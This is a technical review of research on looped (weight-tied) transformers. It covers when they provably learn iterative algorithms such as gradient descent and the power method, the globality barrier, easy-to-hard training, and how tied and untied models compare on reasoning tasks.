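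Transformers can also learn procedures with branches and dead ends from labelled steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search. The model trains on specially designed traces that record each move, including each return from a dead end, and can then search graphs it has not seen. It writes its steps as tokens and does not loop.

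### The globality barrier

Counting uncorrelated targets works poorly for a task such as graph connectivity, where the rule stays the same and only the graph changes. For such cases, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called the globality degree in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*. It is the smallest number of input positions that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry non-negligible information about the answer. "Non-negligible" means that the information shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the input length.

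Hidden-subset parity with k at most n/2 has globality degree k, because any k − 1 positions are independent of the answer. Parity of all bits is at the other extreme, because the count of ones determines the answer.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. Their test case is the cycle task, in which the input lists the edges of either one cycle of 2m nodes or two separate cycles of m nodes, and the model must decide whether two given nodes are connected. Any m − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least m. The training time of GPT-2-style models rose roughly exponentially with m, and a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for m ≥ 7 within 100,000 iterations of 512 fresh examples each.

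They proved the negative half of the conjecture for one variant of this task, in which there is either one long cycle or three short ones. The theorem covers transformers of polynomial size trained by gradient descent on the population loss, with limits on the precision and size of the gradients. It is not specific to looped models. The proof relies on a symmetry: a randomly initialized transformer has no built-in preference for some input positions over others. Tying the weights across layers, as looped models do, preserves this symmetry, so there is no obvious reason why the result would not extend to them.

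Letting the model compute more before it answers does not help either. Abbe and colleagues extended the theorem to transformers that write to a scratchpad before answering, when training provides no labels for what they write there. Looping without labels for the intermediate steps similarly adds computation but no information about what to compute.

Labelled steps remove the barrier. If the model writes out the running parity after each hidden bit, each new value depends on two earlier tokens, and the globality degree falls to 2. For the cycle task, writing out the cycle node by node from one of the two nodes lowers the degree to 3, and transformers then learn the task easily.

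A model can learn to produce the trace and still not learn a step it can repeat. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on 24-node graphs that took six steps to solve and tested it on graphs of the same size that took 12. It was perfect on the training distribution but failed on the longer problems. A version that could see only the question and the latest state when computing each new state did generalize to the longer problems. This restriction gives the model almost the same form as a looped transformer with re-injection, but the trainer still had to supply the correct states.

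A low globality degree is a limited sign that training will work, because it concerns only beating chance, which can be very easy. In the arrow task, for example, reading a single arrow improves a guess about two or more hops on a long cycle, because it rules out the node one hop from the start. The signal can also favour a shortcut. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80 percent accuracy after about 2,000 iterations, but further tests by Abbe and colleagues suggest that it relied on how many neighbours each node had.

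### Easy problems can replace intermediate labels

The final answer to a short problem is often an intermediate state of a longer one. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can help. In its task, the input gives k permutations of N elements and a starting element. The model has to apply the permutations in order, and before each one it must also apply a hidden permutation. This hidden permutation never appears in the input, so the model has to learn it from the labels. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the whole computation by the same repeated doubling that works on the arrow task.

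If the training data contain only k-step problems, a statistical-query learner needs either N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) grows at least in proportion to k. In principle, about kN log N examples contain enough information. The gap arises because, as with parity, partly correct solutions are almost uncorrelated with the right answer.

Wang and colleagues then added easier problems, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps. They proved that training on these in order of difficulty succeeds with a number of examples per stage that grows roughly as k⁴N⁶. Doubling k therefore multiplies that number by about 16, whereas it would square a number that grew exponentially with k. Mixing all the difficulties from the start also works, with a similar number of examples. Until one layer has learned its part, its attention is uniform and the layer above receives almost no gradient,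 so the layers still learn in order of difficulty.

The proof makes strong assumptions, namely that the model has only attention layers, that its value matrices already have the right form, and that each difficulty level has its own readout. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a standard transformer failed to learn four-step problems when trained on them alone, but learned them when trained on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step problems.

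The theorem also assumes that each layer has its own weights, so it does not directly apply to looped models. A looped model might even benefit more from easy problems, because it can reuse a step learned for one hop in every later loop. The results in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) fit this idea. Its looped models needed long training to answer questions with few hops. One model spent most of its training on questions of up to four hops, then reached 19 hops with very few further updates.

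Easy cases may also explain why the looped models of Sesodia and colleagues learned the arrow task from final answers alone, since the answers to short walks are the intermediate states of long ones. At the same learning rate, the untied model failed until they supervised its intermediate layers.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* reports that training on final answers alone succeeded on eight-hop walks, using a two-layer block looped six or eight times. Some questions can be easy even when the hop count is fixed, because an arbitrary permutation often contains several short cycles. On a seven-node cycle, for example, eight hops lead to the same node as one.

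## Where convergence to the iterative algorithm is proved

For some numerical procedures, training a looped transformer on final answers alone provably leads it to the intended algorithm. The main cases are gradient descent for linear regression and the power method for finding the direction in which a dataset varies most. Training is easier on these tasks than on hidden parity because partly correct weights give partly correct answers, so the loss falls steadily as the weights improve. But the proofs also assume that most of the algorithm is in place before training starts.

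### Gradient descent inside a loop

Gatmiry and colleagues analysed a regression task in which each prompt has n examples. Each example consists of an input xᵢ with d entries and a label yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The hidden vector w stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts. The model must predict w·x_q for a new input x_q. The inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ*, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

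The state Z has one column per example and a last column for the query. The top d rows hold the inputs, and the bottom row holds the labels, with 0 for the query. Each loop computes

Z ← Z − (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ).

This is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the match scores directly as weights. Q combines the query and key matrices, P is the value matrix, and M stops the query column from influencing the others. Gatmiry and colleagues train only a d × d block A inside Q and a vector u inside P, and fix the other entries.

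The inputs in the top rows never change. When u is zero and A is symmetric, each entry r of the bottom row follows the rule

rᵢ ← rᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ (xⱼᵀA xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the examples. At the start, rᵢ is the label yᵢ. After that it holds the residual yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ, the part of the label that the current estimate ŵ of the hidden vector fails to explain. The estimate starts at zero and changes by

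ŵ ← ŵ + (1/n) A Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ.

This is one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error, where the preconditioner A is a matrix that sets how far to move in each direction. The query's entry in the bottom row holds −ŵ·x_q, so reversing its sign gives the prediction, although the model never stores ŵ itself.

In one dimension A is just a step size. Each loop multiplies the error in ŵ by 1 − As, where s is the sample variance, the average squared input in the prompt. Suppose that w is 2 and A is 1:

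| | Estimate when s = 0.8 | Estimate when s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After loop 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| After loop 2 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| After loop 3 | 1.984 | 2.016 |

In both prompts, each loop cuts the error to 0.2 of its previous size, which leaves 0.008 of the original error after three loops. A step size of 1/s would remove the error in one loop, but the weights are the same for every prompt, while s varies. If the true variance is 1 and the prompt has 50 examples, s typically differs from 1 by about 0.2, so a fixed step size near 1, the inverse of the true variance, is a sensible choice.

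### The best weights and the number of examples

Gatmiry and colleagues proved that this choice is close to optimal in any number of dimensions. If A and u minimize the population loss, then u is zero and A is close to the inverse of Σ*, provided that

8Td²/√n ≤ 1/2^(2T).

More exactly, A lies between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times the inverse of Σ*, where c = 8(8Td²/√n)^(1/(2T)). c shrinks to zero as n grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) works out the case of two loops and two dimensions and finds the same limit.

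The theorem imposes a severe condition on n, roughly n ≥ 64T²d⁴16^T. With three loops, this means about 2.4 million examples per prompt in one dimension and 24 billion in ten. At exactly that size, c equals 4, which is too large to constrain A usefully. To guarantee that A is within 10 percent of its target with three loops in one dimension, the theorem would need about 4 × 10²⁵ examples per prompt.

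Experiments suggest that these requirements are artifacts of the proof. Gatmiry and colleagues found that, in five dimensions, A ended up very close to the identity matrix, the correct answer in that setup, even when the prompt had fewer than five examples. They left a proof for small n open.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, objected that a requirement growing exponentially with the number of loops conflicts with the ordinary expectation that more steps of gradient descent give a better answer. They analysed a closely related task, in which the model gets a number α and must produce a vector v such that v·w is close to α. They set the weights by hand so that each loop performs one gradient step, and proved that the error after T loops is at most

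|α| e^(−T/(2κ)).

Here κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the prompt's data matrix XᵀX. It is near 1 when the inputs vary about equally in every direction. If the inputs are normally distributed, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to keep κ below a constant, regardless of how many loops the model runs.

In four dimensions, Chen and colleagues measured an average κ of 4.57 with 16 examples and 1.62 with 128. At those values, the bound guarantees an error below one percent of α after 43 loops with 16 examples and after 15 loops with 128.

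This result concerns what weights can express. Chen and colleagues prove nothing about training, and their experiments run gradient descent directly instead of training a transformer. Their construction also sets the step size from the largest eigenvalue of each prompt's own data, while the model of Gatmiry and colleagues must use the same A for every prompt, so part of the difficulty they hoped to remove remains for a model with fixed weights. With a step size of 1, the error grows with each loop on any prompt whose sample variance exceeds 2, though such prompts are rarer when each prompt contains more examples.

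### Why training reaches the right step size

The loss is highly non-convex in A, so gradient descent could stop far from the best weights. Gatmiry and colleagues ruled this out for gradient flow when Σ* is the identity matrix and u starts at zero. The gradient with respect to u is zero when u is zero, so u stays at zero and only A changes.

The one-dimensional case shows where the proof gets its central inequality. If the sample variance is exactly 1, the loss after T loops is

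ℒ = (1 − A)^(2T).

Its slope is −2T(1 − A)^(2T−1), and squaring that gives 4T²ℒ^((2T−1)/T). A high loss therefore always comes with a steep slope. For matrices, Gatmiry and colleagues proved the similar inequality

‖∇ℒ‖² ≥ (1/16) ℒ^((2T−1)/T),

which holds as long as the loss is above a floor that falls as n grows and rises steeply with T. They call this property gradient dominance. It means that the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is above the floor, so training cannot stop at a bad solution.

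The exponent also determines the speed. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. With an exponent of 1 the loss would shrink exponentially, but the exponent rises towards 2 as the loop count grows, and the gradient near the solution becomes weaker. The time needed to bring the loss below a target ξ is at most of order

(1/ξ)^((T−1)/T).

Making the target 1,000 times smaller therefore multiplies this bound by about 32 with two loops, 100 with three and 500 with ten. A also converged more slowly in the experiments when the model had more loops.

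Because the loss is flat near the solution, a low loss also determines the weights only loosely. In the one-dimensional case with three loops, a step size of 0.7 leaves less than 3 percent of the error, and the loss is about 0.0007. Checking whether A has reached its target therefore requires inspecting A itself.

### What the regression theorem leaves to training

With u at zero, every positive step size in the one-dimensional model already gives gradient descent, so training only adjusts how large the steps are. In more dimensions, training likewise adjusts only the steps, with A setting their scale and direction. In ten dimensions, P and Q together have 242 entries, of which Gatmiry and colleagues fix 132. The convergence theorem also keeps the ten entries of u at zero, so training can change only the 100 entries of A. If A starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, symmetry keeps it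 a multiple of the identity throughout training, so only a single number can change.

The theorem is still informative, because weight tying could have made that number hard to find. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that the usual theory of easy optimization relies on more parameters than looped models have. But the proof does not show that a looped transformer with free weights would learn gradient descent rather than another regression method.

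A model that has learned gradient descent can still fail at regression when the distribution of inputs changes. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that the trained model keeps working on a prompt with a different covariance if, in every direction, the variance stays between zero and twice its training value, with some margin at both ends. Tripling the inputs multiplies the variance by nine. In one dimension, each loop then multiplies the error by 1 − 9 = −8, so after three loops the error is 512 times its starting size. This may partly explain why the regression model of Yang, Lee and colleagues did badly on inputs scaled up by three, although that model was a full transformer and could have learned something other than gradient descent.

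### Training on varied data

A model that must handle many scales needs a different step size, more loops or another algorithm. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) studied prompts whose covariance matrices have eigenvalues anywhere between α and β. They kept the same restricted form of attention and asked how the necessary depth depends on the ratio β/α.

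A model with fewer than about √(β/α) layers cannot solve every such problem, whatever its weights. An untied model can match this limit by using a different step size in each layer. A looped model must repeat the same step, and its known guarantee requires a number of loops proportional to β/α. When β/α is 100, the untied model needs on the order of 10 layers, while the looped model's guarantee requires on the order of 100 loops. Unrestricted attention removes this gap, because a looped model with eight extra layers can then run Newton's method, which needs only about log(β/α) loops.

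Using different step sizes can also produce a shortcut. Suppose the training prompts in one dimension have variances of 1, 1.1 or 10, in equal numbers. An untied model with three layers can use step sizes of 1, 1/1.1 and 1/10, and each layer then removes the whole error on prompts with one of the three variances. On a new prompt with a variance of 8, the same layers multiply the error by (−7) × (−6.27) × 0.2, or about 8.8. A looped model with three loops has to use the same step size in every loop, and a compromise of about 0.16 leaves 59, 56 and 22 percent of the error at the three training variances, but only 2 percent at a variance of 8.

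Gatmiry and colleagues proved general versions of both effects. For some training distributions, an untied model has a global minimum with zero loss whose error on slightly different data grows exponentially with depth. The best looped model remains accurate on most other covariances in the range if the training data include enough prompts with large variance in every direction. In their ten-dimensional experiments, trained looped models were also more robust than untied ones. The theorems compare minimizers of the loss but do not establish which one training reaches, and an untied model may have a good minimum as well as a bad one.

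### The power method, from the answer alone

In *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026) train all the weights. The input is a matrix X of n unit-length data vectors, each with d entries, and a random unit vector a. The model has to turn a towards the principal component of the data, which is the direction that the matrix S = XXᵀ stretches most. The loss is the squared distance between the model's output and the line (or, if several directions tie, the subspace) of principal components. Intermediate states have no labels.

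The power method solves this task by repeating

a ← Sa/‖Sa‖.

In a three-dimensional example with eight data vectors, four lie along the first axis and two along each of the others. S then stretches vectors by a factor of 4 along the first axis and 2 along the others. If a starts with equal components along all three axes, its first component is twice as large as each of the others after one step, four times after two, and eight times after three.

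The model again uses linear attention, with value matrix V and a combined query–key matrix W, but each loop ends by rescaling every column to unit length. This is a form of layer normalization similar to the one in many current language models. Both matrices start at zero, except for one block of V, which starts as the identity matrix and connects the data to the vector a.

Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent from this start changes only two numbers. One block of W is always w times the identity matrix, one block of V is always v times the identity matrix, and everything else stays at zero. With ρ = wv, each loop computes

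a ← (a + ρSa)/‖a + ρSa‖.

At the start, ρ is zero and the model returns a unchanged. In the example above, a loop multiplies the advantage of the first axis by (1 + 4ρ)/(1 + 2ρ). This factor is 1.67 when ρ is 1 and 1.95 when ρ is 10, and it approaches the power method's factor of 2 as ρ grows.

The reduction to two numbers follows from symmetry. Wu and colleagues assume that rotating the data leaves their distribution unchanged. If the active block of W is a multiple of the identity matrix, its gradient must then also be unchanged by every rotation, which is true only of multiples of the identity matrix. Small changes to the other blocks have no first-order effect on the answer, so their gradients are zero. When d = 16, V and W have 2,048 entries in total, all free to change in principle, but w and v describe the whole course of training.

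A larger ρ always lowers the loss, so w and v grow without bound. For large ρ, the slope of the loss is about −C/ρ² for some constant C, and each training step raises ρ by an amount proportional to 1/ρ. So ρ grows as the square root of the number of training steps, and w and v grow as the fourth root. The gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps, so making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps.

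That limit is above zero. In the example, the squared distance to the principal component is still about 0.03 after three exact power steps. A trainer who expected zero loss might conclude that the model had failed, even though it was running the intended algorithm as well as three loops allow. More loops lower the limit, and they help most when the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the second largest.

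In an experiment with 16 dimensions, 32 data vectors and ten loops, training on finite data produced the predicted pattern of weights and roughly the predicted growth. The learning rate was 0.1, four times the largest value the theorem allows for these settings. The experiment used the theorem's special initialization, so it doesn't show what happens when training starts from random weights.

### What normalization changes

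Each loop adds ρSa to the old vector a, but a step of the power method should not retain a. When ρ is very large, the old vector has little effect on the sum. Normalization then rescales the sum to unit length, since a large ρ would otherwise give it the wrong length.

Wu and colleagues tested this in a more favorable training setup, where a single layer without normalization was trained to reproduce one power step directly, with either Sa or its unit-length version as the label. From the same special initialization, ρ converges to a finite value and the loss stays above zero. With normalization, the same kind of training brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

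In the three-dimensional example with Sa as the label, ρ settles at 2/3. Each loop then multiplies the advantage of the first axis by 1.57 instead of 2, or by about 92 over ten loops, compared with 1,024 for the power method. The unnormalized model still finds the principal component, but it needs more loops.

The starting weights are partly responsible for this failure. An unnormalized layer can produce Sa exactly from a unit vector if one further block of W equals the identity matrix and one further block of V equals minus the identity matrix, because together they subtract the old a. Both blocks start at zero, and the layer multiplies one by the other, so neither has a gradient while the other is zero, and training never moves them. Even with these weights, the looped model would still fail, because the subtraction is exact only for unit vectors and the first loop changes the vector's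 length.

### When the architecture overrules the teacher

The proofs so far use linear attention. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) analysed a layer with softmax attention on a classification task, where each label indicates which side of a hidden plane a point lies on. They trained one layer to copy a single step of gradient descent and looped it only afterwards. This avoids the problem of training through many loops, but it requires target outputs for an intermediate step.

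The trained layer performs normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss, instead of the plain gradient descent it was shown. Let zᵢ be the i-th point multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and let θ be the current guess at the direction perpendicular to the plane. The exponential loss is the average of e^(−θ·zᵢ) over the n points, so a gradient step adds to θ the sum of the zᵢ, each weighted by e^(−θ·zᵢ)/n. Softmax attention makes these weights sum to one by dividing them by their total, which is the current loss.

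Zhang and Cao take this as evidence that transformers may find algorithms different from the one used to supervise them. The architecture explains most of the difference. Training starts with all weights at zero, and symmetry again leaves only two numbers to change, which set the step size and the data scale. Whenever both are positive, the layer performs normalized gradient descent. It cannot perform plain gradient descent, so the training loss never reaches zero.

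### How much was left to learn

In all three convergence proofs, the family of weights that training can reach contains little besides versions of one algorithm, and training selects among them. Gatmiry and colleagues restrict the family by fixing weights, while Wu and colleagues, and Zhang and Cao, rely on the starting point and the symmetry of the data. The second approach is closer to ordinary training, since gradient descent could change any weight and they prove why it stays in the family. But it depends on an exact starting point and an exactly symmetric distribution, and neither paper proves that the result holds from a random start.

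Convergence has also been proved for graph connectivity. Ye and colleagues prove it without weight sharing, and Yang and colleagues prove it with a shared block, whose training again reduces to a few numbers.

These theorems suggest that sharing weights across loops need not prevent gradient descent from tuning a procedure the model is already set up to run. They give much less support to the idea that a general looped transformer will find the procedure by itself. The arrow task, for example, requires a model to learn which tokens to match, where to store the current node and when to stop, and none of the proofs involves learning comparable choices.

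| Task | Assumed in advance | Left to training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Linear attention with most weights fixed, u = 0, identity covariance, very long prompts, population loss | The matrix A | Gradient flow brings the loss near its minimum and A near the inverse covariance |
| Principal component | Linear attention with normalization, a special start, rotation-symmetric data, population loss | The numbers w and v | Each loop approaches one step of the power method |
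| Classification | Softmax attention, a zero start, normally distributed inputs, one-step labels, population loss | Two numbers, in a single layer | Looping the trained layer runs normalized gradient descent |
| Producing a vector v | Weights set by hand, step size taken from each prompt | Nothing | The error shrinks exponentially with the number of loops |
| Regression with varied covariances | Restricted linear attention, training data with large variance in every direction | Not analysed | The best shared weights remain accurate on most other covariances in the range |

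## Whether sharing weights makes the algorithm easier to learn

An untied model can compute anything that a plain looped model of the same effective depth can, because its layers can hold copies of the looped block's weights. So any benefit from tying must come from its effect on training. Whether tying helps depends on the task and on settings such as the learning rate, which may suit one kind of model better than the other.

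### The arrow task at equal depth

Sesodia and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on the 16-node version of the task. The looped and untied models had the same width and number of training steps, and almost the same computation per step. They trained each configuration with five random seeds.

At a learning rate of 0.001, no untied model with 2 to 32 layers solved the task. Among looped models with an effective depth of 32, those with blocks of two, four or eight layers solved it in at least four of five runs, but the model that looped a 16-layer block twice never did. At an effective depth of 16, the best looped models succeeded in two of five runs, and no model with a depth of 8 or less succeeded. The task therefore required depth and, at this learning rate, more than two loops.

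The picture changes with the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Four-layer block looped eight times | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The result in the first row is unlikely to be luck. If five successes fell at random among ten runs, all five would belong to the same model only once in 126 times. The second row shows no real difference in reliability, although the looped model succeeded sooner, after 45,000 steps on average against 55,000. The comparison shows that the looped model learns over a wider range of training settings. It does not show that the untied model is unable to learn the task, since even at 0.001, two of five untied runs succeeded with an extra loss on intermediate layers.

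The score of five out of five slightly overstates the looped model's success. Sesodia and colleagues judged success on the last of the five queries in each prompt, where a model can sometimes copy an earlier answer. One of the five looped runs passed on that measure but got only 65 percent of first queries right on four-hop walks. A stricter count would still give four successes out of five.

A model can also walk backwards, so it never needs more than eight steps on a 16-node cycle. Sesodia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 32-node cycles, where going backwards isn't shorter for walks of up to 15 hops. They used a learning rate of 0.0003 and three runs per model. The looped runs mastered walks of up to six, zero and one hops, and all the untied runs mastered walks of up to one hop. Neither architecture solved the task, and these results are weak evidence that the looped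 model's advantage grows with the length of the walk.

### Differences besides tying

The looped models had two features that the untied models lacked. One was a learned vector for the loop number, which seems to matter little, because three of four runs succeeded without it. The other was that the matrices producing each layer's output started at zero, so the block at first passed its state through unchanged. The untied models started with ordinary random values, and Sesodia and colleagues report no run in which both kinds of model started the same way.

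This second difference could affect the result. The zero start comes from *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, which adopted it to keep training stable over many loops, and instability is a common reason for failure at high learning rates.

*Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why models with shared layers and models with separate layers need different settings. Each layer multiplies its output by some factor c and adds the result to the state. Separate random layers add vectors in nearly unrelated directions, so their sum grows only as the square root of the number of layers. A shared layer adds related vectors on every loop, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of loops. In the paper's simplest case, a very wide linear network with c = 1, eight separate layers make the state 16 times larger, while eight loops of one layer make it about 113 times larger. With c = 1/8, eight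 loops make it only 1.5 times larger. Starting the layers' outputs at zero prevents the initial growth.

Training steps add up in a similar way. *DeepLoop* (2026) points out that when the gradients from all T loops point the same way, the update to a tied weight can be up to T times larger than in an untied model. Every loop then uses the changed weight. On this reasoning alone, looped models should need lower learning rates than untied ones, but the opposite happened on the arrow task, perhaps partly because of the zero start.

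Wang and colleagues derive a recipe in which c shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The best learning rate then no longer depends on the number of loops, but it should still be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of distinct layers. By that rule, a 32-layer untied model needs a learning rate about 2.8 times lower than a four-layer block, however often the block repeats. Sesodia and colleagues' untied model began to work when they lowered the rate by a factor of 3.3. Their models did not use the recipe's scaling, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, anyone comparing the two architectures should tune the learning rate separately for each.

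### Degrees of tying

Tying can also be partial. Zhang and colleagues built 12-layer models from G distinct layers used in rotation. With G = 1, a single layer runs 12 times. With G = 3, a sequence of three layers runs four times, and with G = 12, all 12 layers are distinct.

Each model receives a list of rearrangements of a few objects and, at each position, must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The easier task uses all 24 rearrangements of four objects, and the harder one uses 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five. Training lists had up to 32 entries. The table gives the share of positions answered correctly on lists of 64, averaged over three runs.

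| Task | What stays equal | G = 1 | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 4 | G = 6 | G = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 rearrangements | Width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 24 rearrangements | Parameters | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 60 rearrangements | Width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 60 rearrangements | Parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

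At equal width, the fully tied model scores lowest on both tasks. At equal parameter counts, the fully untied model scores lowest on the easier task, and every model with three or more distinct layers fails on the harder one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning the harder task requires reusing weights. They count nine failures in nine runs, although four settings with three runs each make twelve. But at equal width, the models with four distinct layers (G = 4) score best on the harder task, so separate layers cannot be the cause of the failures.

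The difference in width is a more likely cause. To keep the number of parameters constant, the 12-layer untied model has to be roughly a third as wide as the tied one. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a looped model of width 128 did not learn to combine even two rearrangements from the full set of 120 within 40,000 steps, while one of width 256 learned to do so in 6,500.

The scores are also too low to be much evidence about algorithms. On the harder task, a model that solved the first two positions and guessed the rest would score 0.05, and one that solved the first five would score about 0.10. Depth also limits the scores. A looped model that needs all 12 loops to solve 32 positions has none left for the other 32, so it could score at most about 0.52 on the easier task. The ladder mainly shows that the effect of sharing weights depends on whether the compared models have equal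 width or equal parameter counts.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that sharing weights changes which algorithm training finds, because their looped models solve the positions in order while ordinary transformers find parallel methods. Their evidence about ordinary transformers comes mainly from earlier work by Liu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' own models without shared weights did badly on long lists, which fits the argument but does not show that those models used a parallel method.

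### Tasks on which untied models keep up

On some tasks both architectures learn almost equally well. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared untied models with a single layer looped to the same effective depth on three tasks: adding three-digit numbers, following a chain of lookups in a string of letters, and solving symbolic arithmetic problems. Each lookup goes back to an earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it.

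| Task | Untied model | One layer, looped | One layer, not looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 100% (12 layers) | 99.6% | 0% |
| 32 lookups | 99.6% (6 layers) | 99.5% | 49.0% |
| Arithmetic problems | 73.2% (8 layers) | 73.2% | 24.5% |

Looping gave nearly all the benefit of depth with a fraction of the parameters, but did not improve accuracy over the untied model. Saunshi and colleagues wanted to know what the models can express, so they took the addition scores from the best of three runs. Those scores do not measure how often training succeeds, so they do not conflict with the results on the arrow task, where the difference was in how many runs succeeded.

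Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models with about a billion parameters. A 12-layer block looped twice predicted text less well than an untied 24-layer model, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). It was also worse at recalling facts, scoring 9.3 against 11.2. But it scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) and on simple reasoning exercises such as tracing which value a variable holds (51.2 against 47.5). They had tuned the learning rate for the untied model, so a favourable learning rate cannot explain the looped model's gains. But these benchmarks have no known sequence of correct intermediate states, so the higher scores do not show that each loop performs a step of an algorithm.

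The gap in text prediction may come largely from looped models having fewer parameters. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), language models with two loops had an average prediction loss 0.013 nats higher than their untied copies of the same width. Wider looped models with about 80 percent of the untied models' parameters, excluding embeddings, did better than the untied models but used 15 to 22 percent more computation.

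Saunshi and colleagues also tested the effect of making layers similar without reducing the number of parameters. They kept all 24 layers separate but added a penalty that pulled the weights of each four-layer block towards those of the next. A strong penalty raised the cosine similarity between blocks to about 0.98 or more. Perplexity stayed at 7.38, while scores rose to 36.4 on word problems and 57.2 on the reasoning exercises, so the benefit does not depend on having fewer parameters. With a penalty ten times weaker, the reasoning score fell to 42.5, below that of the ordinary model, which suggests that a little similarity is not enough.

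### When the facts are in the weights

Tying weights has a clearer advantage when a model must look up memorized facts more than once. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, models were trained on 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another, and on questions that chain two facts. Five percent of the facts were left out of the training questions, and each test question chained two of these. A four-layer block looped twice learned to answer the test questions, but an untied eight-layer model never got any right, however long it trained.

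The untied model could represent the solution by storing every fact twice, once in its early layers for the first lookup and once in its late layers for the second. But training on a fact that appears only on its own doesn't push the model to store a copy in the late layers. A looped model uses the same weights for both lookups, so one copy is enough. This fits Shaw and colleagues' result that training does not determine the parts of a model that the data never exercise. With tied weights, a question about a single fact also exercises some of the weights used for the second lookup.

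The arrow task differs because the prompt contains all the arrows, and every layer can read them. An untied model still has to learn the lookup operation separately in each layer that performs it.

### An explanation from the loss landscape

Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, attribute the advantage of looping to the shape of the loss landscape. They picture training as moving through a valley with a river along its floor. River directions are those in which the curvature of the loss is below a small threshold (0.02 in their experiments), and valley directions are those with more curvature. In this picture, progress on difficult patterns requires moving a long way down the river.

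Gong and colleagues distinguish two shapes of valley. In a U-shaped valley, all the valley directions have similar curvature, well above the threshold. In a V-shaped valley, some directions are steep and others are barely steeper than the river. They conjecture that ordinary transformers have U-shaped valleys, where training gets stuck on a broad floor, and that looping creates V-shaped valleys, where training bounces between the walls and moves downstream.

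The mathematical argument uses a quadratic loss in which displacement in the valley also pushes the weights along the river. With learning rate η, a displacement in a direction of curvature λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. The total push it gives the river is then proportional to

η Σₖ (1 − ηλ)ᵏ = 1/λ.

A direction with curvature 2 contributes 0.5 to the total push and one with curvature 0.04 contributes 25, so gentle slopes push for much longer. The V-shaped valley has more gentle slopes and can therefore produce a larger total push. From this, Gong and colleagues derive that the looped model reaches a lower final training loss.

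That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The valley shapes are conjectured from measurements of small models. The derivation neglects the river's effect on the valley and assumes that the difference in curvature outweighs any difference in how strongly the valley directions push on the river. For more general losses, it also assumes that the valley directions stay fixed throughout training. The theorems also bound the size of the push but not its direction. The starting displacement in the quadratic model is random with mean zero, so the push is as likely to point upstream as downstream.

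Most of the experiments compare models with the same number of parameters but different depths. Gong and colleagues trained one attention layer, applied either once or three times in a loop, to predict the last symbol of four-symbol sequences. Both models learned the common sequences, but only the looped model kept improving on the rare ones, from about 45 to 55 percent accuracy. The looped model's extra computation alone could explain this difference.

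As a check, they measured curvature in a model with three separate attention layers. Its landscape resembled that of the single layer, with a largest curvature of about 0.28 in the first layer, compared with 2.84 for the looped model. They conclude that looping, not depth, creates the V shape. But changing a shared weight changes all three layer evaluations. If the effects of these changes reinforce each other, this alone can make the curvature up to nine times that of one separate layer, which would account for most of the difference. Larger curvature also doesn't by itself show that training is easier.

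Gong and colleagues built a training method called SHIFT on this account. It trains the model without looping first, then turns on the loops and continues from the same weights. The switch comes in two stages:

1. Wait until the validation loss has stopped improving, which in their basic setting means a gain of less than 0.001 over ten epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Wait a few more epochs for the size of the gradient to settle.

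In the four-symbol task, this rule puts the switch between epochs 100 and 150 out of 600. Looping from the start took about 1.26 times as long and reached a similar accuracy. Switching much later saved more time but left the looped model too little time to converge.

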